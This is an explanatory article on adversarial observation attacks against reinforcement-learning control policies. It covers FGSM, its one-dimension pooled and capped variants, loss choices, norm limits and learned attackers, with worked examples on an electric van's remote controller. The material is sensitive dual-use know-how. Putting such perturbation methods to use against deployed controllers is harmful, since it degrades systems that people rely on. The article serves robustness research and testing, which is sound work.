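# The fast gradient sign method against control policies, and the one-dimension version of the attack

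## Control policies, altered observations and the fast gradient sign method

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) alters the input of a neural network so that the network gives a wrong output. The attacker finds the direction of change in the input that raises the network's error fastest and takes one small step in that direction. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the method for image classifiers, and *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) applied it to control policies. A policy is a function, here a neural network, that maps an observation to an action or to probabilities over actions, such as moves in a video game or settings of an engine.

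Standard FGSM changes every number in the input by the same small amount, ε. A "one-dimension attack" changes only one number, but the term can refer to two versions. In the pooled version, the attacker adds up the sizes of all the changes FGSM would make and changes the one number by that total. In the capped version, the attacker changes it by at most ε. To a first approximation, the pooled attack is stronger than FGSM and the capped attack is weaker.

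### A controller with seven inputs

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. At each time step, the policy receives an observation and selects an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a numerical reward, and the next observation comes from the new state.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning based Energy Management Systems*, studied a small control problem. An electric delivery van carries a combustion engine used only to recharge the battery. A controller on a remote server receives seven numbers from the van, each on a scale from 0 to 1: time travelled, distance travelled, battery charge, fuel used, two GPS coordinates, and the current value of a setting representing the expected length of the trip. The controller has five actions: lowering the setting by 10 or 5, leaving it unchanged, or raising it by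 5 or 10.

The setting affects when the engine starts. The van computes a reference charge, 100% × (1 − 0.9 × distance travelled ÷ setting), capped at 60%, and starts the engine whenever the real charge falls below it. Suppose a van is 30 miles into its trip with half its charge left. If the setting is 50, the reference is 46% and the engine stays off. If the setting is raised to 60, the reference becomes 55%, so the engine starts and burns fuel.

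The rewards during the trip are all penalties. Running the engine costs a little, time spent with the battery under 10% costs sixty times as much, and each change of the setting carries a small charge of its own. At the end of the trip a further term gives back the penalty for whatever fuel the van really needed. The sum of rewards from some step onwards is the return, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

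G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Work on attacks often uses two families of learning method. One is the deep Q-network (DQN), which learns a Q-value for each action, the expected return from taking that action now and following the policy afterwards. The van's network takes the seven numbers as input and outputs five Q-values, one for each action, and the policy picks the action with the highest Q-value. Training adjusts the weights to bring each Q-value closer to a target, which is the reward that followed plus the discounted highest Q-value at the next state.

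Actor-critic methods train two functions together. The actor is the policy, and it outputs either probabilities over actions or a continuous quantity such as a thrust. The critic estimates the expected return from the current state. Training uses this estimate as a baseline, making an action more likely if it turned out better than the estimate and less likely if it turned out worse. After training, the actor chooses actions without the critic.

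The two families look much alike to an attacker because each gives a smooth function from observation to action. With a DQN, a small change to the input alters the chosen action if it gives a different action the highest Q-value.

### Adversarial examples and the size of a change

*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a survey by Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), defines an adversarial example as an input designed to make a model err while still resembling a valid input to a human. The difference between the altered input and the original is the perturbation, η. The definition comes from work on images, where a person can look at both versions. Nobody looks at the van's seven numbers that way, so for a controller "resembles" has to be replaced by a numerical limit on η.

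There are four common measures of the size of η. L∞ is the largest change to any single dimension. L2 is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared changes. L1 is the sum of the absolute changes. L0 is the number of dimensions that change at all; strictly it is not a norm, since doubling every change leaves the count where it was. The three kinds of attack come out differently on the van's seven inputs, with ε = 0.02:

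| Perturbation | L∞ | L2 | L1 | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense: all seven inputs change by 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.053 | 0.14 | 7 |
| Pooled budget: one input changes by 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 1 |
| Per-dimension cap: one input changes by 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1 |

The dense change has the same L1 size as the pooled change and the same L∞ size as the capped one. Whether an attacker has stayed within the limit therefore depends on which norm defines the limit.

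Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the network's architecture and weights and can compute gradients directly, while a black-box attacker lacks this information. Wiyatno and colleagues use "black-box" only for an attacker who sees just the model's outputs. Huang and colleagues also use it for an attacker who never queries the target but can train a substitute policy in the same environment. The substitute is useful because a perturbation computed on one network often works on another, a property called transfer.

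### From a linear function to a network

Goodfellow and colleagues began with the precision of the input. An ordinary digital image stores 8 bits per pixel, so it discards any detail finer than 1/255 of the range. A classifier should not change its answer when every pixel changes by less than that, but their derivation explains why it may.

Take a linear function of d inputs, w·x = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d. Adding η to the input changes the output by w·η, which is the sum of the terms wᵢηᵢ. Suppose that no ηᵢ may exceed ε in either direction. Each term is then largest when ηᵢ has size ε and the same sign as wᵢ, in which case it contributes ε|wᵢ|. Pushing one input to its cap uses up nothing that another input could have had, so the attacker can do this everywhere at once. The best perturbation is

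η = ε·sign(w)

and it raises the output by ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|), or εmd if m is the average size of a weight.

The perturbation's effect on a linear function grows in proportion to the number of inputs, d, while its L∞ size stays at ε. If the weights have an average magnitude of 0.1 and ε is 0.01, the output of a function with seven inputs moves by 0.007. The game-playing policies that Huang and colleagues attacked take in the last four screen images at 84 × 84 pixels, which makes 28,224 inputs, and the output of a linear function with that many inputs would move by about 28. Random noise of the same size has a much smaller effect when d is large. If each input moves up or down by ε at random, the changes mostly cancel. The expected change in the output is zero, and for weights of equal size the typical change grows only with the square root of d, reaching about 0.17 with 28,224 inputs.

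The number of inputs alone does not determine how easily a small controller can be fooled. If the average weight is held fixed, the van's controller should be harder to fool than a game-playing policy at the same ε, because small changes to its seven inputs do not add up to much. But a network with few inputs may well respond steeply to each of them.

A neural network is not linear, so Goodfellow and colleagues approximated it by a linear function near the current input. Let J(θ, x, y) be the loss, the measure of error that training drives down, for a network with weights θ, input x and correct label y. For a small η the loss at x + η is roughly J(θ, x, y) + ∇ₓJ·η, where ∇ₓJ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The gradient now stands where w stood, and the same reasoning gives

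η = ε·sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)).

The fast gradient sign method uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, ∇ₓJ, to change the input so that the loss rises. The weights stay fixed, whereas training changes them to lower the loss. The method is called "fast" because backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients in a network, computes all of ∇ₓJ in one backward pass. The loss requires a correct label, y, which a policy doesn't have, so Huang and colleagues had to supply a substitute.

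The sign function discards the size of each gradient entry, so an input that barely affects the loss is changed by the same amount, ε, as the input that affects it most. Under an L∞ limit this doesn't weaken the attack, because changing one input less would not allow a larger change to another. Under a limit on the total change, it would waste some of that total on inputs that barely affect the loss.

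In early tests, the method sharply increased classifiers' error rates. It involves no approximation for logistic regression, which separates two classes by a linear function. On a logistic regression model that distinguished handwritten 3s and 7s, it raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25, with pixel values between 0 and 1. A deeper network, tested on all ten digits at the same ε, misclassified 89.4% of the altered images with an average confidence of 97.6%. On small colour photographs, the error rate was 87.15% at ε = 0.1. A change of a quarter of the pixel range is visible, but Goodfellow and colleagues point out that the digits are almost purely black and white and that people still read them without difficulty. In their best-known example, ε is only 0.007, about the smallest step of an 8-bit image, and the classifier labels a panda as a gibbon. All these figures are for undefended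 networks from 2014.

The explanation for FGSM has held up less well than the method itself. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. When they traced a network's output scores along the FGSM direction, the curves did look piecewise linear, and the wrong answers were stable over a wide range of ε. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linearity assumption directly by computing the linear pieces of a network along the line from an image to its FGSM version. The line crossed many pieces, and tended to cross more than a line in a random direction did, which contradicts the claim that the network is linear around the input. This is less of a problem for the method, which only needs the slope at the input to remain a fair guide over a distance of ε. The slope can change from piece to piece without changing by much.

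A related argument explains why adversarial examples transfer between networks. A perturbation raises the loss if it is large enough and points broadly in the direction of the gradient. Networks that learn the same task tend to learn similar functions, so a direction that raises one network's loss often raises another's. Goodfellow and colleagues used a deep network to make adversarial digits, then tested them on a shallow linear classifier. When both models misclassified a digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time.

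Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps instead of one. It recomputes the gradient at each new point and pulls the input back whenever the total change exceeds the limit. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026), a benchmark of attacks on policies, uses ten steps of ε/10 each.

### What the attacker touches and what changes as a result

In the usual threat model, training is over, the policy's weights stay fixed, and the attacker sits between the sensors and the policy. In the van's case, the attacker is somewhere on the link to the server. The van sends its seven numbers, the attacker adds η, and the controller receives the altered numbers. Other attacks, surveyed in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), corrupt the reward signal, the actions or the weights, some of them during training. FGSM against a policy, in the form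 that Huang and colleagues introduced, alters only observations, and only at test time.

So the attacker never changes the environment's true state directly. The van still has half its charge, whatever the server receives. The effect comes by way of the action. With s for the true state, π for the policy and t for the time step, the sequence runs:

1. The sensors report sₜ, and the attacker turns the report into sₜ + ηₜ.
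2. The policy selects aₜ = π(sₜ + ηₜ).
3. The environment moves from the true state sₜ to sₜ₊₁ under the action aₜ.
4. The sensors report sₜ₊₁, and the attacker computes a new perturbation.

Suppose the van is again at 30 miles, with the setting at 50 and the engine off. The right choice is to leave the setting alone, but the altered numbers lead the controller to choose "raise by 10". The reference charge rises to 55% and the engine starts. By the next step, the van has actually used more fuel and the setting is 60, so the controller would have to continue from there even if the attacker stopped.

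An attack on a policy can affect its later inputs, whereas a classifier's mistake on one image doesn't change the next image. *ARB4WM* (2026), a robustness benchmark for continuous control, notes that perturbations can change actions, future states and accumulated returns. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes perturbations that compound along a trajectory. Many changed actions barely reduce the return, because a neighbouring action was almost as good or because the policy recovers a few steps later, but one changed action at a bad moment can ruin an episode. The fraction of actions an attack changes is therefore a poor guide to how much it reduces the return. FGSM increases a loss at the current step without accounting for later effects, and whether the changed action leads to a bad outcome depends on the environment.

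### How exposed trained policies remain

Recent surveys are not much more reassuring than earlier ones. In *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ilahi, Usama and colleagues (2020) wrote that the weakness ruled out critical uses such as smart grids and autonomous vehicles until it was addressed. Wu and colleagues reviewed work from 2021 to 2025 and concluded that the field still had no universal solution and that most defences suit particular kinds of attack. Mohan and colleagues reached the same conclusion about the defences in June 2026.

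Mohan and colleagues' own measurements show that vulnerability varied with the policy and the attack. They tested six trained policies, three algorithms on each of two kinds of task, at values of ε from 0 to 0.05. They plotted return against ε and divided the area under the curve by the area for the policy without an attack, so 1.0 means no loss. On LunarLander, a simulated landing craft with eight observed numbers, a DQN fell to 0.793 under FGSM. A soft actor-critic (SAC) policy lost little under FGSM, scoring 0.967, but fell to 0.590 under PGD. Because the area includes small values of ε, the loss at ε = 0.05 was probably worse than these figures suggest. The DQN and SAC figures are not strictly comparable, because the perturbation was limited by L∞ for discrete actions and by L2 for continuous ones.

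On a simulated highway where policies observe 25 numbers, no attack lowered any undefended policy's score below 0.969. These scores don't establish that all the policies are robust. One policy, trained with the common algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimization), scored exactly 1.000 under every attack and with every defence, including defences that distort the observation enough to severely impair the SAC policy on the same highway. A policy whose action hardly depends on its observation would get the same scores.

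## The loss whose gradient the attack follows

An image classifier's loss depends on a correct label, but a policy's observations are unlabeled. Nobody has marked which of the van's five actions was right at mile 30, and the reward at that step only partly indicates which one was.

The attacker therefore has to choose a loss, and that choice determines what kind of mistake the attack tends to produce. It can also change which input the two one-dimension attacks pick, because the pooled and capped versions both select the input with the largest entry in the loss's gradient.

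### The preferred action as the label

Huang and colleagues assumed that the trained policy performs well and used its own choice as the label. The attacker runs the policy on the true observation x and notes the action with the highest probability, a*. A distribution with probability 1 on a* and 0 on every other action then stands in for the correct answer. The loss is the cross-entropy between this distribution and the policy's probabilities π. In general cross-entropy is a sum over all actions, −Σ pᵢ log πᵢ, but here every term except one has pᵢ = 0, which leaves

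J(x) = −log π(a* | x).

The loss J is zero when the policy is certain of a*, its most probable action, and grows as the probability of a* falls. The attacker keeps a* fixed, computes the gradient of J with respect to the observation, and adds ε·sign(∇ₓJ) to the observation. To first order, this change lowers the probability of a* as much as any change within the limit can.

Attackers of image classifiers already used the model's top label when they lacked the true one. An accurate classifier's top label is usually the true label, so the substitution rarely matters. It is much harder to know how often a policy's top action is the best one.

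### Why a greedy policy gives no gradient

The construction works directly for policies that output probabilities, but a DQN's policy always takes the action with the highest Q-value, so that action has probability 1 and the others have 0. A small change to the observation usually doesn't change which action has the highest Q-value, so the probability of a* stays at 1 and the loss stays at 0. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, and since the sign of zero is zero, FGSM would leave the observation unchanged. Where two actions tie for the highest Q-value, the output jumps and has no gradient.

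Huang and colleagues got round this by passing the Q-values through a softmax, which turns any list of numbers into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(Qᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(Qⱼ/T),

with the temperature T set to 1. Only the attacker uses these probabilities. The policy goes on taking the action with the highest Q-value. At T = 1 the gradient of the loss works out as

∇ₓJ = Σ pᵢ(∇ₓQᵢ − ∇ₓQ_a*), summed over the actions other than a*.

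Each rival action contributes the direction that closes its gap with a* fastest, and likelier rivals count for more.

Suppose a policy observes two numbers and has three actions. The table gives each action's Q-value at the true observation and how steeply that value changes with each input.

| Action | Q-value | Slope in input 1 | Slope in input 2 | Softmax probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1 | −2 | 0.547 |
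| B | 1.5 | 3 | 1 | 0.331 |
| C | 0.5 | −4 | 0 | 0.122 |

The preferred action is A, and the loss is −log 0.547, or about 0.60. The gradient is 0.331 × (2, 3) + 0.122 × (−5, 2), or about (0.05, 1.24). Both entries are positive, so FGSM raises both inputs. With ε = 0.15, and if the slopes hold over that distance, the Q-values become 1.85 for A, 2.10 for B and −0.10 for C, so the policy takes B. At the true state B is still worth 1.5, so the attack lowers the value of the chosen action by 0.5.

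The softmax depends on the units of the reward. If every reward is ten times as large, the Q-values are 20, 15 and 5 and the policy behaves as before, but the softmax gives A a probability of 0.993. The length of the gradient falls from 1.24 to 0.24, even though the slopes have grown tenfold. With rewards a hundred times as large, it falls to about 7 × 10⁻²⁰.

The shrinkage doesn't affect FGSM at first, because the sign of an entry doesn't depend on its size. But in 32-bit arithmetic, the probability of A rounds to exactly 1 once its lead over the other actions exceeds about 17, and A's own slope then usually drops out of the computed gradient. At a lead of somewhat over 100, the remaining probabilities round to zero as well, and the computed gradient is zero, as it is for the greedy policy. In a table of results, this failure looks like robustness. A higher temperature, which divides the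 Q-values before the softmax, avoids it.

### Aiming at the worst action

In the example the attack moved the policy to its second choice, which was not a bad one. Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, objected to Huang's loss on these grounds: making the best action less likely need not make the worst one more likely. A classifier has no "worst" label, and any wrong answer counts as a success for the attacker. A policy does have a worst action, which they define as the one with the lowest Q-value in the current state, a_w. Their loss is

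J(x) = −log π(a_w | x),

and the attacker lowers it, stepping against the gradient, so that a_w becomes more likely. For a DQN, the probabilities again come from a softmax.

In the example the worst action is C. The direction that makes C more likely is (−5.05, 0.76), so the attacker lowers input 1 and raises input 2. A one-dimension attack, pooled or capped, would change input 1, whereas under Huang's loss it would change input 2. With the same sign step of ε = 0.15, the Q-values become 1.55, 1.20 and 1.10, and the policy still takes A. At ε = 0.25 they become 1.25, 1.00 and 1.50, and the policy takes C, whose unperturbed Q-value is 1.5 lower than A's. Huang's loss at ε = 0.25 still leads to B. Targeting the worst action does more damage when it succeeds, but it may need a larger perturbation to succeed.

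Pattanaik and colleagues added a check that Huang's attack lacks. They took the gradient direction, limited by its L2 length, and tried several random step lengths along it. For each candidate step, they found the action the policy would take and looked up that action's Q-value at the true state. They kept the step whose action had the lowest Q-value.

On two small control tasks, this attack lowered the reward more than Huang's did. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss, because much of the improvement probably came from checking candidates. Random noise with the same check beat both Huang's attack and a version that followed the gradient for the same number of steps without the check.

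Both losses look at a single action. Wang (2022), in *Attacking and Defending Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, argued that the attacker should instead minimise the expected Q-value of whatever the policy does:

Σₐ π(a | x + η) Q(x, a).

The probabilities come from the altered observation and the Q-values from the true one. An attacker who has only the policy lacks these Q-values, and here the assumption of optimality returns in a stronger form. If the policy is optimal in the sense that its probabilities follow a softmax of its Q-values, then log π(a | x) equals Q(x, a) divided by a constant, plus another constant. Minimising the expected Q-value is then the same as maximising

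−Σₐ π(a | x + η) log π(a | x),

the cross-entropy between the altered and unaltered policies. In the three-action example, with the softmax as the policy, the gradient of this loss is about (−0.60, 0.43), which has the same signs as the attack on C.

The condition is demanding because a policy can reliably pick the best action without ranking the bad ones correctly. Late in training it rarely tries the bad actions, so it has little chance to learn which is worst. When Wang compared the three losses on Atari games using projected gradient descent, all three almost disabled policies with standard training. The losses differed mainly against policies that had trained under attack. Wang also identified the worst action from the policy's probabilities instead of its Q-values, so the comparison didn't test the loss of Pattanaik and colleagues in its original form.

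### Continuous actions

A policy that outputs a thrust or a set of joint torques has no list of actions to rank. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, whose main subject is training against attacks of adjustable strength, defines two losses for this case. Let μ(x) be the actor's output and ρ the L2 length of the perturbation. Both attacks have the form

x′ = x − ρ·g/‖g‖₂,

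which follows the gradient itself instead of its sign, so inputs with larger gradient entries change more. They differ in g.

FGM_C moves the actor's output towards a target action a:

g = ∇ₓ‖μ(x) − a‖².

The target cannot be the current output, because the squared distance would then be at its minimum and the gradient would be zero. The attacker instead draws the target a at random from within 0.00005 of the current output. Because the gradient is divided by its length, the step has size ρ however close the target is, and the target only determines the direction in which the action starts to move. FGM_C finds changes to the observation that affect the action, regardless of whether the new action is worse.

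FGM_QAC uses the critic, here a network q that estimates the Q-value of an observation and an action together:

g = ∇ₓ q(x₀, μ(x)).

The critic receives x₀, a copy of the true observation that stays fixed during differentiation. The gradient therefore passes from the critic's value to the action, then back through the actor to the observation. Moving the observation against this gradient makes the actor output an action with a lower critic value.

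Pattanaik and colleagues had used a critic in a similar way for DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), an actor-critic method whose actor outputs a single continuous action. Their gradient has an extra term:

∇ₓQ = ∂Q/∂x + (∂Q/∂a)(∂a/∂x).

The first term measures how the value would change if the environment were really in a different state, which the attacker cannot bring about. A critic gives lower values to states in which the van's battery is emptier, so the first term pushes the attack towards reporting an empty battery. But a false report does harm only through the action that follows, and a controller that starts the engine too early may do little harm. Holding x₀ fixed removes this term. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (2022) does the same in a multi-step attack, on the grounds that the critic may generalise poorly to states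 it has not seen, so holding its input fixed makes the optimisation more stable.

FGM_QAC in particular can start with a gradient of zero. This happens when the actor already chooses the action with the highest critic value, because a slight change of action then leaves that value the same to first order, unless the best action lies at the edge of the permitted range. A trained actor's action is rarely exactly at the maximum, so some gradient remains, but it partly reflects small mismatches between actor and critic, and dividing by ‖g‖₂ scales it up to full size. Taking several steps helps, since the gradient grows once the action has moved away from the maximum.

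Errors in the critic can weaken the attack even away from the maximum. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) points out that a critic-based attack fails if the critic has learned poorly or its gradients are uninformative, since the attacker then has no correct direction to follow. The paper proposes two alternatives. In the Robust Sarsa attack, the attacker watches the fixed policy act and trains a new critic for it, with an added objective that keeps the critic stable under small changes. This attack sometimes did much better than one using the critic from training. The Maximal Action Difference attack uses no critic and searches for the observation at which the policy's action distribution differs most from its distribution at the original observation.

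So no single loss is a reliable test of a policy. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) measures each policy's robustness by the most damaging result from six kinds of attack, with 30 settings for Robust Sarsa alone.

### Changing the action and lowering the return

Huang's loss can be used to change a policy's action even if the policy isn't optimal, but the method assumes optimality so that the change does harm. If the preferred action is a mistake, an attack that makes it less likely may help the policy. The assumption worked well enough on the Atari games that Huang and colleagues tested, where returns fell sharply, but those policies were the best performers from each training method.

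A theorem makes part of the relation exact. Russo and Proutiere (2019), in *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies*, bounded the loss of value by how far an attack can shift the action probabilities. Let α be the largest shift that any permitted perturbation causes in any state, measured as half the sum of the absolute changes in probability. Let R bound the size of the reward and V the size of the unattacked policy's value. The expected discounted return then falls by at most

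2α(R + γV) / (1 − γ).

An attack that cannot shift the probabilities cannot lower the return. The bound is much less informative about attacks that can. With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, V can be as large as 100. A one per cent shift in the probabilities (α = 0.01) then gives a bound of 200, which is the largest possible fall in return, so the bound doesn't establish whether such a shift is harmless or disastrous.

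*Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026), which describes an open-source tool for testing policies, still says that FGSM gets around the missing labels by assuming the attacked policy is optimal. This assumption is awkward for a test, since people test a policy because they doubt it.

Gross and colleagues demonstrated the attack on Mountain Car, where an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley within 200 steps. For each state the car passed through, they recorded whether FGSM changed the policy's behaviour. Most of the vulnerable states lay near the start and on the left, where the car builds up momentum. These results show where the policy is vulnerable, but not how many climbs fail because of the attack.

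### The attack as a decision problem

Q-values estimate future rewards on the assumption that the policy runs undisturbed after the current step. An attacker who alters every observation makes that estimate wrong. An action that looks harmless because the policy would soon recover from it may be the most damaging choice if the attacker can prevent the recovery.

Russo and Proutiere therefore treated the attack as a reinforcement learning problem in its own right. The attacker sees the true state s and sends the policy an altered state s̄, which must lie within a distance ε of s. The policy acts on s̄, the environment moves on from s, and the attacker earns the negative of the policy's reward. With P for the environment's transition probabilities and r for its expected reward, the attacker faces

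- transitions P̄(s′ | s, s̄) = Σₐ π(a | s̄) P(s′ | s, a),
- rewards r̄(s, s̄) = −Σₐ π(a | s̄) r(s, a).

An attack is a rule χ that assigns an altered state to every true state, and the optimal attack is the rule with the highest expected return for the attacker. If the attacker knows the environment and the policy, it can compute this rule with standard planning methods. If not, it can learn the rule by trial and error, without seeing the policy's weights.

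For a deterministic policy, the value to the attacker of sending the altered state s̄ when the true state is s is −Q(s, π(s̄)). This resembles the quantity behind FGM_QAC, but here Q is that of the policy under continued attack. Russo and Proutiere call the earlier gradient attacks a first-order approximation because those attacks rely on the undisturbed policy.

A small grid example shows the effect of the approximation. An agent on a 6 × 6 board receives a reward of −1 per step until it reaches the top-left or bottom-right corner, and the attacker can replace the cell the agent observes with a neighbouring one. Under the optimal attack, the agent never reached a corner from most starting cells. Under an attack modelled on Huang's, it still reached one from many of those cells, in up to 11 steps. An attack modelled on Pattanaik's was close to optimal, but the agent still reached a corner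 from at least one cell where the optimal attack prevented it.

Russo and Proutiere could not solve the problem exactly on larger tasks, so they trained the attacker with DDPG. They compared it with the attack of Pattanaik and colleagues, which they had found the most effective of the gradient methods. The table shows the change in average discounted return under an L2 limit of ε = 0.05, for the policies the attacker trained on.

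| Task | Policy | Gradient attack | Learned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car, discrete actions | DQN | −14.5% | −49.9% |
| Cartpole | DQN | −6.3% | −16.5% |
| Mountain Car, continuous actions | DDPG | −1.0% | −10.4% |
| LunarLander, continuous actions | DDPG | +0.4% | −17.9% |

The gradient attack did almost nothing to the two policies with continuous actions. Russo and Proutiere point to the smoothness of policies trained with DDPG and, on LunarLander, to inputs that they had not put on a common scale. The extra term in Pattanaik's critic gradient may also have contributed. If a well-trained actor chooses actions near the critic's maximum, the useful part of that gradient is close to zero and the extra term dominates. The LunarLander policy would have seemed robust if tested with this attack alone, but the learned attack reduced its return by almost a fifth at the same ε.

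The learned attacker had the advantage of many practice episodes against the policy, which FGSM doesn't need. DDPG isn't guaranteed to find the best attack, so the figures in the last column are lower limits on the possible damage.

Gradient attacks and learned attacks can be combined. In a further run on Mountain Car, where the worst possible score is −200, Russo and Proutiere used the gradient of a cross-entropy loss, aimed at the policy's least likely action, to guide the attacker's exploration during training. The mean return was −103.4 without an attack and −134.6 under a gradient attack. It fell to −163.2 under an attack learned with random exploration and to −173.6 when the gradient guided exploration. The improvement depended heavily on the training parameters.

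*Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes loss-based attacks as limited because each type of loss restricts the search to part of the space of possible attacks. That space contains every function from true to altered observations that stays within the perturbation limit. Searching all of it takes a lot of computation, and *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* warns that training an attacker by reinforcement learning may become intractable when the state space is large. The attacker chooses two numbers at each step on Mountain Car, and would choose 28,224 against the Atari policies of Huang and colleagues. FGSM needs one backward pass per time step in either case.

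## The limit on the perturbation: every dimension a little, or one dimension a lot

The gradient of the attacker's chosen loss shows how strongly each input affects that loss. Depending on the size limit, the best perturbation for the same gradient may be a small change to every input or a large change to one.

### The best step under each limit

Let g be the gradient of the loss at the true observation. To first order, a perturbation η raises the loss by g·η, which is called its gain. Huang and colleagues found the perturbation with the largest gain under each of three limits. They scaled the limits so that the ordinary FGSM perturbation, which changes each of the d dimensions by ε, exactly meets all three. The limits are therefore ε for the L∞ norm, ε√d for the L2 norm and εd for the L1 norm.

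Under the L∞ limit, the best perturbation is the dense one, ε·sign(g). Its gain is ε‖g‖₁, where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of g's entries.

Under the L2 limit, a larger change to one input leaves less for the others. The gain equals the length of g times the length of η times the cosine of the angle between them, so it is largest when η points along g. This gives

η = ε√d · g/‖g‖₂,

with a gain of ε√d‖g‖₂.

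Under the L1 limit, all the changes draw on one total, εd. Each unit of change to input i raises the loss by |gᵢ|. Any amount spent on another input would therefore do at least as much on the input with the steepest slope, k. The attacker changes only that input, by

η_k = εd · sign(g_k),

and the gain is εd‖g‖∞, where ‖g‖∞ is the largest absolute entry of g. This is the one-dimension attack with a pooled budget.

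Wang and colleagues give the one-dimension formula as x + εd·e_k, where e_k is 1 in dimension k and 0 elsewhere, so it always raises the input, whatever the sign of g_k. If g_k is negative, this lowers the loss and makes the policy more certain of its preferred action. The formula may only be a misprint, since their L1 attack did the most damage in most of their tests.

With a per-dimension cap, the one-dimension attack changes only input k, the one whose gradient is largest in absolute value, by ε·sign(g_k), for a gain of ε‖g‖∞. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, 2022) splits known attacks into interchangeable parts. Its basic step for an L0 attack has the same form, with the sign of the gradient at the steepest input and zero at every other input.

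Suppose the van's controller has the invented gradient in the table below and ε is 0.02. The total L1 budget is then 7 × 0.02 = 0.14.

| Input | Gradient | Dense (L∞) | L2 | Pooled budget (L1) | Per-dimension cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time travelled | 0.10 | +0.020 | +0.004 | 0 | 0 |
| Distance travelled | −0.60 | −0.020 | −0.027 | 0 | 0 |
| Battery charge | 0.90 | +0.020 | +0.040 | +0.140 | +0.020 |
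| Fuel used | 0.05 | +0.020 | +0.002 | 0 | 0 |
| First GPS coordinate | 0.20 | +0.020 | +0.009 | 0 | 0 |
| Second GPS coordinate | −0.10 | −0.020 | −0.004 | 0 | 0 |
| Trip-length setting | 0.40 | +0.020 | +0.018 | 0 | 0 |
| **Gain** | | **0.047** | **0.062** | **0.126** | **0.018** |

Both one-dimension attacks alter the battery reading. The pooled attack has 2.7 times the gain of the dense attack, and the capped attack has well under half the dense attack's gain.

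### Why the order is fixed

The order of the three scaled attacks is the same for every gradient. Dividing each gain by εd leaves the mean of the absolute gradient entries for the dense attack, their root mean square for the L2 attack and their maximum for the pooled attack. In the example these are 0.336, 0.446 and 0.9. A mean never exceeds a root mean square, which never exceeds a maximum, so

‖g‖₁ ≤ √d‖g‖₂ ≤ d‖g‖∞.

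A perturbation that changes each input by at most ε has an L2 length of at most ε√d, and any perturbation of that length has an L1 size of at most εd. The L1 attacker can therefore use every perturbation available to the dense attacker, and many others. So for any network, linear or not, the best perturbation within the L1 limit is at least as damaging as the best one within the L∞ limit. For a linear function, the best L1 perturbation changes only one input, but this isn't guaranteed for other functions.

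The pooled attack's advantage depends on the scaling. If all three limits were set to 0.02, without the factors √d and d, the gains would be 0.047 for L∞, 0.024 for L2 and 0.018 for L1. The order would be reversed, and the L1 attack would become the capped attack. The two one-dimension attacks follow the same rule, but the pooled attack's limit is d times larger, so its gain is always exactly d times the capped gain.

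The capped attack can never have a larger gain than the dense attack, because its single change is one of the d changes the dense attack makes. The gain given up by leaving some inputs unchanged may be small. In the example, changing only the three steepest inputs by 0.02 each produces a gain of 0.038, or 81% of the dense attack's.

### Concentrated and spread gradients

The gaps between the attacks depend on how evenly the policy's sensitivity is spread over its inputs. The next table compares the example with two extreme gradients. The absolute values of their entries also add up to 2.35, so the dense gain is the same in every row.

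| Gradient | Dense | L2 | Pooled budget | Per-dimension cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven entries of size 0.336 | 0.047 | 0.047 | 0.047 | 0.007 |
| The example | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.126 | 0.018 |
| One entry of 2.35, the rest zero | 0.047 | 0.124 | 0.329 | 0.047 |

If the gradient is equally large in every input, pooling the budget in one input is no more effective than spreading it across all of them. The pooled attack is seven times as strong as the dense attack when only one input has a nonzero gradient, and in that case the capped attack is as strong as the dense one.

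How much a one-dimension attack gains relative to the dense attack depends on the steepest input's share of the sum of absolute slopes. The capped attack achieves that share of the dense gain, which is 38% in the example. The pooled attack achieves d times as much, which is 2.7 times the dense gain in the example.

Both ratios depend heavily on the number of inputs. If the steepest of an Atari policy's 28,224 inputs accounts for 0.1% of the summed absolute gradient, a capped attack on that input gains a thousandth as much as the dense attack. A pooled attack would gain 28 times as much as the dense attack if one pixel could change by the whole budget.

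### When one input has too little room

Changing one pixel usually can't use the whole L1 budget. The Atari policies take 28,224 inputs between 0 and 1, so at ε = 0.001 the L1 budget is 0.001 × 28,224, or about 28. Each input can change by at most 1, and only if it starts at 0 or 1. The attacker therefore has to change at least 29 inputs to use the whole budget, or 57 if they all start at 0.5. In general, if inputs are scaled from 0 to 1, an attacker must change at least a fraction ε of them to use the whole L1 budget.

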